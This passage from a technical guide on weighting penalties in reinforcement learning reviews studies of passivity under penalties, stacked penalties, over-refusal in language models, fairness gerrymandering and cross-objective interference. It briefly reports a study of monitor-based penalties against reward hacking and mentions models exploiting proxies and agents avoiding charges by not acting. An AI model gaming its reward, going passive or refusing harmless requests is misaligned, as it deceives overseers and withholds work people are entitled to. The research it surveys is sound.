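The penalised agent took more productive actions, so inaction can't explain the fall in violations. The difference in completed tasks is within the variation between seeds, but the model rarely completed a task with either reward, so this test could easily miss a real loss of ability. The full method also gives credit for following the rules, and if any of the productive actions earned that credit, their number is not an independent measure.

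Li and Shi recommend penalising specific bad actions, never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. This advice needs an exception for penalties that an agent can't avoid by doing nothing. Roy and colleagues' requirement that their video-game character reach its goal imposes such a penalty, and it helped to prevent passivity. Li and Shi also recommend keeping the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act, pairing each penalty with a credit for the permitted alternative, and making sure the agent can find that alternative early in training. In their tests, the penalty without the credits and a few demonstrations did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules.

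Several small penalties can add up to a large one. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a text generator with separate penalties for echoing its prompt, repetition, lack of variety, recognisable patterns and empty responses. Together they outweighed the usual reward of 0.1 to 0.8, and the model fell back on echoing familiar text, one of the behaviours the designers had penalised. The designers cut the penalties by 60–75%, and now recommend keeping the combined maximum below half the typical reward. That rule might suit penalties on style, but many exploits would still gain more reward than they lost.

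In language models, over-penalising often appears as over-refusal. One remedy, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), is a reward from OpenAI that gives nothing to unsafe answers and little to safe but unhelpful ones. If a full answer would be unsafe, the model can get a high reward by offering a safe alternative. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses separate rewards for safety and helpfulness, and adds harmless and ambiguous requests to the training data to reduce refusals.

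Designers can also make the opposite mistake and keep raising a penalty's weight when the weight isn't the problem. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) studies a simulated agent that can pass through pillars at a penalty of 0.2 per step. The researchers raised the penalty to 5 and then to 10, with ten seeds each. Neither increase matched the effect of adding a potential-field term, which depends on the distance to an obstacle. A collision penalty, however large, gives no information until the agent hits something. The researchers acknowledge that a still larger penalty might work, but it might also overwhelm the reward for reaching the goal.

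### When the cost is low but the harm remains

A system can bring its measured cost to zero while the harm continues somewhere the measure doesn't reach. Group averages make this easy. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example that works for a lender with equal numbers of applicants in four groups. Suppose it approves every Black man and every white woman, and refuses everyone else:

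| Approval rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The lender approves men and women at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate. A penalty on those two gaps is therefore zero, even though the lender refuses every Black woman and every white man. If half of each of the four race-and-sex groups would repay, the lender also passes an equal-opportunity test on race and on sex.

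Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments in which common fairness methods often passed tests on single attributes but failed substantially on combinations of them.

Checking every combination becomes difficult as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, and an audit may also need to cover broader groups that share only some of them. Kearns and colleagues show that finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a well-known learning problem that no efficient method is expected to solve in every case. Their result also suggests that, in practice, an auditor can train an ordinary model to predict the lender's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the model does better than chance, its predictions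 identify a group with an unusual approval rate.

They also build this search into training. In each round, an auditor finds the group with the worst violation and the learner adjusts to reduce it. In a test on crime data, this gave similar false-positive rates across a large family of groups defined by 18 attributes, while keeping error low enough for the classifier to be useful. But no method can protect every possible group. Any imperfect system is unfair to the group made up of the people it misjudged, so designers have to decide which attributes can define a group before they look at the errors.

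A penalty based on a detector needs the same caution. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that simple penalties based on a hack detector's verdict gave limited protection and lowered task performance. They tested these penalties on Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

### Gains on one objective, losses on another

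Training can also improve the penalised quantity while worsening something else the designers want. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) studies this in language models trained on mathematics problems with three rewards. Each reward was 1 or 0, and they were given for a correct answer, for clarity (a marked answer and visible steps) and for being shorter than the average response so far in training.

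They say an objective suffers interference if it falls from its peak while another improves, and the fall exceeds both the usual variation between measurements and 15% of the objective's range during training. They tried ten ways of combining the rewards on three small models, and 19 of the 30 runs showed interference. Accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19. Eighteen of these runs used one of the two Qwen2.5 models and one used Qwen3, so a combination that is safe for one model may be harmful for another.

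To find out whether the other objectives caused the loss, Lu and Jiang also trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on each objective alone. These are averages over three seeds:

| Rewarded objectives | Accuracy, steps 20–40 | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 50.6% | 59.4% | 53.5% | 505 |
| All three, equal weights | 46.5% | 50.0% | 35.9% | 113 |
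| Conciseness only | 0.3% | 15.3% | 0% | 2 |

Training with the three rewards together raised the model's accuracy by 34 points, from 2% before training. But accuracy was lower than with training on accuracy alone, by about 18 points at the end, 9 at the best checkpoint and 4 early in training. A team that compared the result only with the model's starting accuracy, or stopped its test early, could have missed most of this loss.

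The conciseness reward may be part of the problem. Its target is a running average, which falls as the responses get shorter, so the model has to keep shortening them. Bian and colleagues' record of the shortest correct answer tightens in a similar way. A fixed target might do less harm.

Other tasks showed the same pattern. The share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as their average length fell from 73 tokens to 19. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their coverage score, based on how much of a reference summary they included, fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while their faithfulness score rose. The faithfulness score measures only how much of the generated summary matches the reference, so a summary with almost no content can score well.

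Lu and Jiang prove that a small training step raises an objective if the covariance between the combined score and that objective is positive, meaning that responses with a higher score also tend to do better on the objective. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens long, and two wrong ones, 1,000 and 0 tokens. With a penalty of λ per thousand tokens, the covariance between correctness and the penalised reward is 0.25 − 0.5λ. When λ is above 0.5, wrong answers score higher on average, so the next step will tend to lower accuracy. Designers can estimate this covariance from a sample of responses before they train.

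A positive covariance describes only the next small step, so it does not guarantee lasting improvement. In the mathematics runs, the covariance was negative for fewer than 1% of prompts, yet accuracy fell well below its peak.

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. At the highest target, accuracy ended with 74% of the total weight. Final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while responses lengthened from 116 tokens to 189. Fixing accuracy's weight at 74% might have done as well. COVER slowed gradual declines but did not stop the summaries from collapsing. With a larger model, most of the targets tested did not reliably help.

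### What to try next

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Every penalised version does worse than the zero-weight run | The baseline had little of the fault, or the cost signal measures the wrong thing | Test where the fault is large, then reconsider the cost signal |
| Results rise and fall unpredictably with the weight | Differences between training runs | Add seeds before explaining the pattern |
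| Violations fall, but so does the amount of work | The system avoids charges by not acting | Lower the weight, or require a minimum rate of task success |
| The model refuses more harmless requests | The weight on harm is too high, or the cost model overestimates harm | Reward safe partial help, and add harmless and ambiguous requests to training |
| The cost barely changes at any weight | All the weights are below break-even, or the charge comes too late to guide learning | Recalculate the break-even weight, or charge for earlier warning signs |
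| The cost falls, but the independent outcome doesn't improve | The harm continues where the cost signal doesn't measure it | Check subgroups and read a sample of cases by hand |
| The outcome improves, then declines | Another objective dominates, or the system has begun to exploit the proxy | Use the best checkpoint, train on each objective alone, and give more weight to the one that declines |
| The penalty works in one setting and fails in another | The designers tuned the weight to one task, model or competitor | Repeat the sweep in the new setting |
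| The proxy return falls, but the independent outcome improves | The penalty has removed reward that came from an exploit | Keep the penalty, and confirm the result with new seeds |
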